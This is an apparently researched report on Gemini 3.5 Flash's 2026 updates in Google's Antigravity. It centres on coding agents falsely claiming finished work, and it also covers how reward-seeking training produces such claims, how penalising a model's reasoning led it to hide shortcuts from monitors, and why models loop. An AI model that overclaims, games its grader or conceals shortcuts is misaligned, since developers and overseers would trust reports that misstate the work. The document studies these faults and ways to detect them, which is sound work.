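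The phrase "blind spot" also changed meaning. In May it referred to Google's failure to measure token use on simple tasks. In June, Android Authority used it for Low's weakness on tasks that were harder than they looked, and Ubergizmo wrote that the update aimed to correct that weakness. Android Authority was unsure whether the update applied to Low or to Medium.

The claim is still plausible. Google told users from the start to choose a higher level for complex tasks, and the game-building results show how far success can fall at low effort. But this general tendency isn't evidence that Low was worse than Google had led users to expect. Showing that would require comparing Low and Medium on the same difficult tasks in Antigravity.

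Users who said they had tried Low complained instead about how much it consumed. In *Feedback on Gemini 3.5 Flash Token Efficiency and Model Selection*, a developer who had used both levels called the model highly capable at structured tasks but found its token use high even at Low. Another user, in a forum thread about shared quotas, reported that two queries with Flash Low had used 10% of the quota.

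## The June update and what Google said it changed

On 2 or 3 June 2026, two weeks after the launch, Google replaced the version of Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity. The exact day is uncertain because the best evidence is a copy of Android Authority's report saved on 3 June, when the article was twelve hours old. traeai's *Varun Mohan on X* reproduces a post in which Mohan wrote that the new version "boasts much less and has higher endurance on harder tasks." Google posted the same sentence on its developer forum in reply to users who had been debating whether the model was an improvement.

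Google published little else about the change, and the first half of the sentence is ambiguous.

### Two readings of "boasts much less"

In product announcements, "boast" usually takes an object, as when a phone boasts a larger battery. If Mohan used it this way, a noun is missing after "less", and the new version had much less of something, such as token use or wordiness. But "boast" can also be used without an object, in which case Google meant that the model had stopped bragging about its work.

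Some evidence suggests that a noun is missing, since "verbosity" would name a fault that Google knew about. Users had complained about token use since the launch, and a week earlier Google had added the Low variant to reduce it. In July, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* presented Gemini 3.6 Flash as a response to feedback on 3.5 Flash, and said it was less verbose and used 17% fewer output tokens on the Artificial Analysis index.

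However, companies boast of what a product has, so "boasts much less verbosity" would be a strange way to praise one. Mohan had also given a figure for the Low variant's saving, 45%, and would have had good reason to give another if the new version used far fewer tokens. And if the June version had already fixed the wordiness, Google would have had less to fix in July.

The bragging reading needs no missing word, since "boasts" and "has" can share a subject. It also fits what users had written. In the forum thread *Is Gemini 3.5 Flash Actually an Improvement?*, one complained that the model lied about having finished something, and another that it acted busy and only pretended to work. (Others in the thread liked the model. One used Medium for 90% of tasks and High for planning, and found the results much better than before.)

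The second half of the sentence also supports this reading. Suppose the agent on the invoice task makes its first edit, announces that the dates are fixed, and stops while the shipping labels are still broken. It has both boasted and given up early. A model that waited until the tests passed to send that message would boast less and show more endurance. By contrast, much lower token use would conflict with higher endurance, because an agent that keeps going for 30 turns where it used to stop after 20 rereads more than twice as much text.

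The phrase also appears on the forum, but that adds little evidence because whoever posted it there may have copied Mohan's post. The phrase is clearly more likely to be a boast, though a one-word correction from Mohan would overturn that reading.

"Endurance" is vague too. It could mean that the agent works through more steps before it stops, or that it stays on course during a long session. In the thread *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a user said they had asked the model to assess a proposed AI architecture, and that it kept compacting and verifying until they switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had it diagnose the logs. The first agent kept running without making progress, so more steps would only have used more of the user's quota.

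### How the press retold the sentence

Android Authority repeated "boasts much less" without an object in its summary and in the article. It strengthened "higher endurance" to "significantly higher endurance" and applied it to software engineering. It also described the update as a fix for the drop in quality that unnamed developers had supposedly noticed at Low.

That diagnosis came from the press, not Google. Mohan did not mention the Low variant or a drop in quality in the announcement. Android Authority thought Google might have changed only Medium, in which case the update could not have fixed Low.

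Ubergizmo left out the boasting and described endurance as superior performance on complex reasoning. But an agent can keep working for forty turns without reasoning any better on any of them.

The strangest version is on traeai, which publishes machine-written summaries of posts. Its summary says the new model has "substantially reduced parameters." Parameters are a model's weights, so this would mean Google had substituted a smaller model. Nothing in Mohan's post suggests that. The software apparently inserted "parameters" as if the post were missing a noun, then added faster responses as another benefit.

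| Account | "Boasts much less" | "Higher endurance on harder tasks" | Reason for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan | Original wording | Original wording | User feedback |
| Android Authority | Unchanged | Significantly higher endurance in software engineering | Quality drops at Low |
| Ubergizmo | Omitted | Superior performance on complex reasoning | Quality drops at Low |
| traeai's summary | Fewer parameters | Better at complex tasks, more stable | User feedback |

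### What the update covered

The reset applied to Gemini quotas in Antigravity, on both free and paid plans. Android Authority refers more loosely to all free and paid Gemini users in its summary, but describes the reset as applying only to Antigravity in the article itself.

When the new version arrived in early June, subscribers could not see how much of their weekly quota they had used, so they had no easy way to tell whether it consumed more or less than the old one. Users asked for a bar showing how much was left, and Mohan took note of the request. Later that month, Nokiapoweruser reported that Google had added a display of quota use, with explanations and warnings as users approached a limit.

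Google did not say which effort levels had changed. Replacing the weights would probably have affected all three, since Mohan had explained in May that Low differed only in its effort setting. A change to the serving settings could have affected just one.

Google also did not say what had caused the faults. A model might claim success too early because its training rewarded confident endings, or because compaction had removed the instruction to run the tests. New weights might fix the first problem, but the second would require a change to the harness. When Google released another version later in June to stop the model repeating text, it did say it had found the root cause, according to Nokiapoweruser.

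It is also unclear whether developers who called the model from their own programs received the new version. The June copy of the release notes from Tech Dev Notes has no entry for it, and neither do the notes that Google (2026) published up to October. This is only weak evidence that the developers' model stayed the same, because Google may not log new versions that keep an old name.

Google has kept better records of other updates. It gave a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash its own dated name. It also dates the versions of the Antigravity agent that developers can call, and when it replaced the May version of that agent in September 2026, it published a table comparing seven capabilities, from file editing to web search. The table showed that the new agent edited files by replacing lines, while the old one rewrote the whole file.

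The June version of Gemini 3.5 Flash had neither a dated name nor such a table. One forum user replied to Google's announcement by asking for a changelog, a version label, or at least a blog post, so that people would not have to search scattered posts for changes. Without a label, a developer who reported a fault in June could not easily say which version had produced it.

### What a before-and-after test would need

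Even with the same harness and effort level, a fair comparison of the two versions would need many tasks. If a model solves 60% of a large pool of tasks, its score on a random sample of 100 typically differs from 60% by about five percentage points. That variation could easily hide a five-point improvement.

A standard formula gives the number of independent tasks needed for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

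*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For success rates of 60% and 55%, the bracket is 0.4875 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so *n* is about 1,530 runs per version, or about 3,060 in total.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces this number, because only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort level on Terminal-Bench, 13 of 89 tasks (about 15%) switched between success and failure. The last column below assumes that two versions of Gemini would differ on the same share of tasks.

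| Success rates | Tasks per version, different tasks | Tasks per version, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 58% | 9,490 | 2,940 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 470 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 115 |

Even if both versions were tested on the same tasks, an 89-task benchmark could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more. Repeating each task helps separate luck on a single attempt from a lasting difference on that task, but it would not solve this problem. Running each task 17 times would give 1,513 results from the same 89 problems, and a version that happens to suit those problems may do worse on others.

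A company could have afforded the test. The 3,060 runs would have cost about $4,900 at $1.59 each, the list price of the sample job used to judge the Low variant's saving. But if only the model in Antigravity had changed, a tester would have had to work within a subscription. In late May, after both increases, the Pro plan allowed Vermeulen's agent a little under nine hours a week, enough for 52 tasks of ten minutes each. Even a test with matched tasks, which needed only 470, would have taken nine weeks, and Google replaced the May version after two. The $200 plan might have been enough if its allowance in Antigravity was also 20 times that of Pro, but the tester would have had to start almost at once, without knowing that a new version was coming.

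Google's claims would have been easier to check than a small change in the success rate, because "much less" implies a large effect. If the May version wrongly reported success in half of its failed runs and the June version in a quarter, a tester would need about 55 failed runs from each to detect the difference. If 40% of runs fail, that means about 140 tasks per version. The tester would also need hidden checks to establish which runs had failed, and someone who did not know which version had written each message to judge whether it claimed too much.

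Testing endurance would require long tasks and a precise definition. One option is to count runs that end before the work is complete while the agent still has time and tokens left. The tester should count runs stuck in a loop separately, because otherwise a version that never stops would appear to have excellent endurance.

Google published no such comparison, and neither Android Authority nor Ubergizmo cites one. In July, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) compared the new model with 3.5 Flash without specifying which version of 3.5 Flash. Its scores for 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro and both lengths of the MRCR long-text test exactly match the launch figures. Google probably reused those figures, since retesting even the same model would be unlikely to reproduce all four scores exactly.

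The same table shows why comparing scores published on different dates is risky. Google reported a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score of 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and 73.8% in July, but its release notes list no new version of the model in between. A reader cannot tell whether Google measured the model differently or changed it without listing the change.

Independent scores are also hard to compare. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, recorded a launch score of 55.3 on Artificial Analysis' index, while Artificial Analysis' comparison with a Qwen model gives 3.5 Flash 52 at high effort. The difference could reflect a decline in the model or just a different set of tests in the index. For a before-and-after comparison, a tester would have to rerun the launch-week tasks after the update with the same settings.

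### Detecting a change in a hosted model

It is much easier to show that a model has changed than to show that it has improved. A developer could send the same short request 100 times before and after a suspected update and count how many answers begin with the word "Done". If the count rose from 40 to 60, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The developer would know that something had changed, but not whether the model's code was any better.

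*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code, which a developer could easily remove. Similarly, a new version of an agent that words its final messages differently may fail an automatic check even if its work is just as good.

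Chen and colleagues could make this comparison because OpenAI offered the two versions under separate, dated names. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a method for checking a provider's claim to be running a particular model with public weights. They collected repeated answers from the provider and from the original weights, and tested statistically whether both sets could have come from the same source. Of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original weights.

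Google does not publish Gemini's weights, so an outsider could use this method only with answers saved before the update. A developer who had saved answers in May could have determined whether the model behind the name gemini-3.5-flash changed in June. The same test inside Antigravity would have been harder to interpret, because Google could have changed the standing instructions Antigravity gives the model at the same time.

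### The retirement of Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, seven weeks after the June update. Google DeepMind based it on 3.5 Flash. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*, it needs fewer turns and tool calls, makes fewer unwanted edits and gets caught in loops less often. The output price fell from $9 to $7.50 per million tokens. The model also uses 17% fewer output tokens, so the total cost of output falls by about 31%.

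Some of the largest gains were on long tasks. The score on DeepSWE, a test of lengthy software engineering tasks, rose from 37% to 49%, while the Terminal-Bench score rose by less than two points. On the MRCR test at a million tokens, the score rose from 26.6% to 54.0%. Google was evidently still improving performance on long tasks in July, whatever the June version had achieved.

Google also warned that the new model sometimes took extra exploratory steps on routine website work, and that human evaluators preferred the visual designs earlier models produced. In the forum thread *Flash 3.6 Is WORSE than 3.5*, one user kept 3.6 Flash for simple questions but considered 3.5 much better for agent coding.

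On 8 October, less than five months after launching gemini-3.5-flash, Google deprecated it. Google removed the model from the menu of Google AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and began redirecting API requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

For most programs, rerouting is more convenient than an error message, and the new model is cheaper. But some programs may stop working. Developers sometimes write the beginning of the model's answer themselves to control its format, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rejects requests that end this way. Other programs may keep running with different results, and their developers may not notice unless they read the release notes. Sending new tasks to the old name also no longer tests any version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, including the one from June.

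## False claims of finished work

The June announcement most likely meant that Gemini 3.5 Flash's reports on its own work had become less boastful. A coding agent's reports can be boastful in three ways, one of which is far more harmful than the others.

On the invoice task, the agent would be engaging in self-praise if it suggested moving all date formatting into one function and called this an excellent idea. It would be overconfident if it changed a line and predicted, before running any tests, that every date would now be right. It would be overclaiming if it wrote that all the tests pass when one had failed or it had never run them.

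A developer can ignore the praise, and the first test run will expose a wrong prediction. A false report about the tests is worse because it removes the reason to run them. The developer then puts the change online, and customers discover the broken shipping labels.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines overclaiming as a final message that asserts an action or a degree of completion that the agent's own records contradict. The definition excludes intent, which nobody can observe, and the quality of the code. An agent therefore overclaims if it falsely writes "I ran the tests", even if its code is perfect, but not if it stops halfway and says so.

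Overconfidence can be hard to distinguish from overclaiming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The same errors came back because the routine it called discarded every instruction it was given. The agent had made the edit, but it had no evidence that the edit worked.

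Yang and colleagues also measured the extra work such claims caused. In 286 cases where a user challenged a report and the agent admitted the problem, sorting it out took a median of three more user messages, 22 model responses and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the time users spent reading and checking. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages, 37 responses and 12.7 minutes.

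On a metered plan, the responses matter most because each call rereads the whole session. If a session already holds 100,000 tokens, 22 more calls read at least 2.2 million tokens, though caching reduces what they cost. These are only the cases that users noticed.

### What users reported about Gemini

The user who wrote in *Is Gemini 3.5 Flash Actually an Improvement?* that the model "lies about having finished something" gave no example. In the most detailed complaint in the thread, a user asked the model three or four times to narrow a single list and pointed to the exact place in the code, but saw no change on the screen and finally switched to another model. The user didn't mention what the agent had reported, so it may have failed without falsely claiming to have finished.

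The same user later gave Gemini 3.5 Flash some harder tasks and was pleased with the results. The user who ran most tasks at Medium preferred it to its predecessor, but thought it did so well partly because it suited a harness they had tuned. Another favourable comment mentioned Antigravity 2.0 right after the model, so some of the praise may be due to the new application.

The best evidence of self-praise is Hern's post *working with an ai model mirror*. Hern used Gemini 3.5 Flash to maintain a code repository, and it constantly complimented its own suggestions with phrases such as "this is a great idea!" It also ran scripts without asking unless Hern told it in each new chat to ask first or only read files. Hern was more amused than angry, and kept using the model while checking its work more closely. The post doesn't describe a false claim of finished work, and a model that praises its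 own ideas may still report its test results accurately.

A later forum post, *Gemini 3.5 -3.8 flash review on real ML and DS jobs*, gives a much clearer account of overclaiming, but by a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The poster used that model in Antigravity on a software project and had another coding model review the results twice.

In the first round, the agent left a module incomplete and referred to something that didn't exist, so the application could no longer start. The agent also disconnected an unrelated feature. Even so, Antigravity recorded the task as verified and the relevant tests as passed.

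The agent corrected those faults and again reported success. The reviewer then ran every server-side test, and several that had passed before the change now failed. The agent had run only some of the tests but reported that all the relevant ones passed. The reviewer thought the code could be good and well structured, but did not trust the agent to certify its own work. A reviewing model can also be wrong, but it is unlikely to be mistaken about whether an application starts.

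Reports like these can show in detail how a fault happens, but not how often, because people who lose hours to a false claim of finished work have more reason to post than people whose tasks were completed correctly. Antigravity has so many users that a fault in one session in a hundred could fill a forum thread as easily as a fault in one in three.

User complaints are also poor evidence of which model is more honest. The user who accused 3.5 Flash of pretending to work thought Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't do this. But when Smyth and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the command-line version of Antigravity, it misled the user about unfinished work in 34 of 40 runs.

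### How often agents overclaim

Those 40 runs were part of OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files. One task is to turn a software team's backlog into a plan, another is to check mathematical proofs, and the other three are code reviews. All the files fit in each model's context window, and nothing prevents the agent from reading them. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews.

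They used the logs to determine which files the agent had read. A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file, whether by opening the file or through a search. A second model then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files.

Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the skipped files 27.5% of the time, and admitted skipping them in the remaining fifth. The table shows four of the models, and its last three columns cover only incomplete runs.

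| Model | Runs that covered every file | False claim of a full review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that reported that their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew that part of the work remained.

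Antigravity 2.0 lets agents start other agents, which could share the reading. In a separate experiment with Claude and GPT models, requiring agents to split up the reading this way increased the number of complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, each model still misled the user at least 83% of the time.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday coding. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested mid-2026 models. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating on a task is different from misreporting it, but the rates of both may well fall together.

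Yang and colleagues studied ordinary work instead. They checked 435 reports, each from a different randomly chosen session in which developers had used coding agents on public projects, against records of what the agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes miscounts and wrong technical explanations. However, in a separate collection of 339 claims from cases in which the agent had admitted the problem, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

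So a developer who delegates a day's worth of small jobs can expect some reports of finished work to be wrong. Neither study tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, so they can't show whether it was worse than other models in May or had improved in June.

### How training could produce false claims

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of tests, another model or a person.

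Suppose the invoice task is part of this training and the grader is a model that reads the agent's final message and skims the code. In one attempt, the agent fixes one of the three date formats and reports that two remain. In another, it does the same work but reports that all the dates are fixed. A grader that doesn't check the other two formats will score the second attempt higher because the job looks finished. Training then makes that kind of message more likely, although the code was no better.

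A little arithmetic shows how good the grader has to be. Let an accepted report of finished work earn 1 point, and an honest report of partial work earn *r* points. If the grader catches a false claim with probability *d* and then gives nothing, the false claim earns 1 − *d* on average. It therefore earns more than the honest report whenever

*d* < 1 − *r*.

If honest partial work earns 0.3 points, the grader has to catch more than 70% of false claims before honesty scores better on average. If the grader also deducts a point for each false claim it catches, the average score for a false claim falls to 1 − 2*d*, where *d* is the share caught, and the threshold drops to 35%. If an honest admission also earns 0.6 instead of 0.3, the threshold drops to 20%. A company can reduce the incentive to make false claims without a perfect grader, but not if it scores every admission as a failure.

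Many training systems give one score to the whole attempt, so they reinforce a false statement in an otherwise good attempt along with the good code. Smyth and colleagues also describe how the behaviour can arise even when the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them, it never learns the difference between claiming success and achieving it. That difference appears only when a user sets a longer task. Better graders would help with the first problem, but the second requires training tasks that the agent sometimes can't finish.

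Some direct evidence supports this account. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its reasoning model o3 on graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change but still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Either the fix didn't carry over to long reviews, or the rest of the training outweighed it.

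*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes a model follow what it believes its grader wants. Ordinary behaviour couldn't show this, because models trying to help their user and models trying to please their grader act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt wouldn't have been conclusive either, since a capable model might recognise the test.

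They therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. One copy of o3 learned from invented documents that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

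| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep its promise, and nearly always did when it believed that the grader valued honesty, but its honesty depended on that belief much more than in earlier versions. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style preferences, such as the type of quotation marks, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their response to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little. This suggests that later versions weren't simply responding more strongly to anybody's wishes.

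This makes the training explanation more credible but doesn't prove that it applies to Gemini. The versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, the growth varied from one test to another, and breaking a promise is not quite the same as inventing a test result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has since introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework could help separate the possible causes of overclaiming.

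In Antigravity, false reports could also come from compaction, if it removes a failed test from the history.

### Whether less boasting means more honest work

Fewer false claims of finished work would help the user if the model finished more of its work or reported what it hadn't finished, but not if it just left out whether the work was finished.

Grok-4.6 misled users about incomplete reviews more often than Claude Opus 5 did, even though it made far fewer false claims. It made false claims in 10% of its incomplete reviews, against 59% for Opus. But it so often didn't mention the missing work that it misled the user in 76% of those reviews, compared with 59% for Opus. Counting only false claims would rank the two models in the wrong order.

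Google found a similar problem when it trained a model with penalties for what the model wrote in its reasoning. This was a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on a later Gemini model, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage about the training run.

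Over that run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of its solutions that suggest cheating, such as shortcuts that satisfy a grader without doing the task, became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less.

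If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

The result is only an analogy for the June update and isn't evidence about it. It comes from a different model, which was penalized for its private reasoning rather than for the final message a user reads. That model also learned to hide an admission, whereas a model that boasts less leaves out a claim. Most importantly, Google has not disclosed how it reduced the boasting. It may have rewarded the agent for running the tests before reporting, which could have made the reports more accurate.

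*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, is closer in one respect, because the penalty applied to the model's output. When training penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, the model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. If something similar happened in a coding agent, a developer who read the reasoning to check a suspiciously modest report might find no mention of cheating there either.

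Yang and colleagues suggest a test to distinguish honest reports from merely noncommittal ones. An evaluator writes three reports on the same piece of work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting. This matters because an agent can avoid every false claim by committing to nothing. Its user would then have to check all of the work, including the parts the agent had already tested properly.

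### Comparing the report with the code

Until a model's reports are reliable, a developer has to compare them with what happened. Yang and colleagues propose a question for each type of claim: which outcome the work has established, what the record contains, whether the evidence belongs to the right version, and what supports an explanation. These questions lead to the following checks for the invoices.

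| Claim in the agent's report | What to check |
|---|---|
| The dates are fixed | Every place where the shop prints a date, and not just the edited one |
| All tests pass | The complete output, including how many tests ran |
| The fix is live | Which version of the code the shop is running |
| The shared function caused the fault | Whether undoing that one change brings the fault back |

An agent can cite a genuine passing result that does not prove its claim. In one case, an agent cut a code checker's output to one line, which said that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. In another case, an agent reported that a website was healthy and running its fix. The site was healthy but still running the old code.

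The reviewer of Gemini 3.8 Flash found most of its faults by starting the application and running all the tests. The reviewer found the rest by checking how the program handled errors, which the agent's own tests mostly did not cover. Reading the list of changed files also helps, because a change to a file unrelated to the request may explain why another feature has stopped working.

A second model can do part of the checking. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the agent's report and the records of its work, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those that human annotators had identified, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector, a more detailed procedure in which the same model compares each claim with the records, raised those figures to 87% and 91%.

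Some of those false alarms occur because FaithDetector is too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it. Yang and colleagues also warn against using such a detector as a grader in training, since a model might learn to write false claims that the detector misses.

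A second model also has to read the session's records, which uses more quota if it runs on the same plan. Developers can run the tests themselves without using quota, so it makes sense to do that first and use the second model only for claims that tests can't settle.

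## The repeating-text fault and the second new version

By 20 June 2026, less than three weeks after the first June version, Google had put another version of Gemini 3.5 Flash into Antigravity. It was meant to reduce text looping, in which a model keeps repeating the same words without ending its answer. Nokiapoweruser, a small news site, reported that Google had found the root cause of unusually high rates of looping. Google also reset weekly quotas for all users.

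The site refers to an announcement by Google but doesn't quote it or name who made it, and it notes that Google gave no technical details. Some of the site's other claims are its own inferences, such as that engineers had reproduced the fault and isolated its trigger. Still, users learned more than they had from "boasts much less", because they knew which fault the new version was supposed to fix. The reset was also easier to justify this time because it gave users back the quota they had lost to looping answers that produced nothing.

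"Unusually high" implies that some looping was normal, and users had complained about it in earlier Gemini models. Data_Doctor wrote in *Antigravity , 3 flash infinity loop* that Gemini 3 Flash had looped endlessly several times in one week. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled hundreds of lines in Antigravity with phrases such as "Yes" and "End thought", according to *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*. Developers who sent Gemini 3 Flash more than 100 prompts at once reported in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview* that 3–5% of requests looped until they reached the output limit. If the rate rose with the load, the serving system was probably involved, because the model's weights don't change with the number of requests.

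### Whether the first June version caused it

In the post *Gemini 3.5 Flash Constantly Repeating itself*, an Antigravity user wrote that the agent had only recently begun to get stuck. The user found this especially annoying when several agents worked as a team, because it could take a while to notice that one of them needed help. An edit to the post links the fault to "the recent update" of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

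The post is undated, but the forum numbers its threads in order, and a higher-numbered thread, *Gemini 3.5 Flash and flash-latest Free Tier API failing immediately*, existed by 20 June. The user could therefore have meant the version Google released on 2 or 3 June. If the post is older than that version, the "update" was probably the launch of the model or of the Low variant.

The early June version could plausibly have caused the fault. Google announced it as having higher endurance, and training that discourages an agent from stopping early might also make the model worse at ending an answer. But the timing alone doesn't prove this, and higher endurance could have produced more loops even if the model had become no more prone to them, because an agent that works for longer has more chances to get stuck. If each call has a 0.5% chance of a loop, a task of 20 calls has about a 10% chance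 of running into at least one, and a task of 100 calls has about a 39% chance.

The user thought the model was at fault because the repetition appeared in Antigravity's code editor, the new desktop application and agents started by other agents. But all three may use the same harness, so a case from outside Antigravity would be better evidence. Workalizer's *Addressing Gemini 3.5 Flash Repetition*, a post on a vendor's blog, describes a developer whose own program received duplicated words from the model until the answer hit the output limit. Antigravity's harness can't have caused that. However, the post doesn't establish when it happened, and the developer's program may still have been using the May version, in which case that version could loop too.

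### How repetition feeds itself

A language model's next token depends partly on what it has just written. Tables, lists and song choruses in the training text often repeat phrases, so when a phrase has already appeared several times in a row, the model is likely to write it again, and each copy makes the next one more likely.

Let *r* be the chance that another copy of the phrase follows the last one. The expected number of copies, including the first, is

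1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

That makes 2 copies if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99.

A constant *r* can't easily explain answers that loop all the way to the output limit, which is 65,536 tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A four-token phrase reaches that limit after 16,384 copies. At *r* = 0.99, the chance of that many copies is less than one in 10⁷¹, and *r* would have to be about 0.99996 to give an even chance. So *r* almost certainly rises during the loop, and some loops may then never end on their own. For example, if the chance of escape is one half after the first copy and halves with each further copy, about 29% of loops continue until something outside the model stops them.

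*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports this climb in a model with public weights. When a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. The researchers also measured attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Most of the attention went to the very beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. That works well for ordinary writing, but once copies of a phrase fill the recent text, they get a larger share of the attention, which makes another copy more likely.

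### Why reasoning models start to loop

Early language models often repeated themselves, especially when they always chose the most likely token. Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020, and later research linked it to repetition in the training text. Better training data and larger models then reduced it. The problem returned with reasoning models, perhaps because their training examples often return to an earlier point, for example by restating a fact or starting again.

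In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same passage of about 30 words at least 20 times. With no randomness in the choice of tokens, a small model called OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model it had been trained to imitate looped in 4%. Because a perfect imitation would loop no more than the original, Pipis and colleagues blame errors in what the small model had learned. The small model looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

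To see how such an error leads to a loop, they built an artificial task. A path leads from a starting point to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. At each point, the training examples take the correct step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time. Returning is easy to learn, but the correct branch is hard to pick out. A model that can't tell the branches apart divides the 70% equally and gives each branch 14%. Its most likely single choice is now to return to the start, so a model that always takes the most likely option goes back every time. With *n* branches and a chance *p* of returning in the training examples, this happens whenever

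*p* > (1 − *p*)/*n*.

A small model trained on this task did get stuck in this way. Without randomness, it reached the goal in about 5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from guessing a branch. In a variant of the task, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in 1,000 with an endless trip between the start and the junction. This was enough to make the model increasingly certain to go back once it had started doing so.

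Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, breaks many loops but doesn't repair what the model has learned. In the same variant, the model still took an average of 67 steps at a high temperature, compared with 25 for a perfect model. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. Developers can't use it with newer Gemini models, because Google has ignored the setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash.

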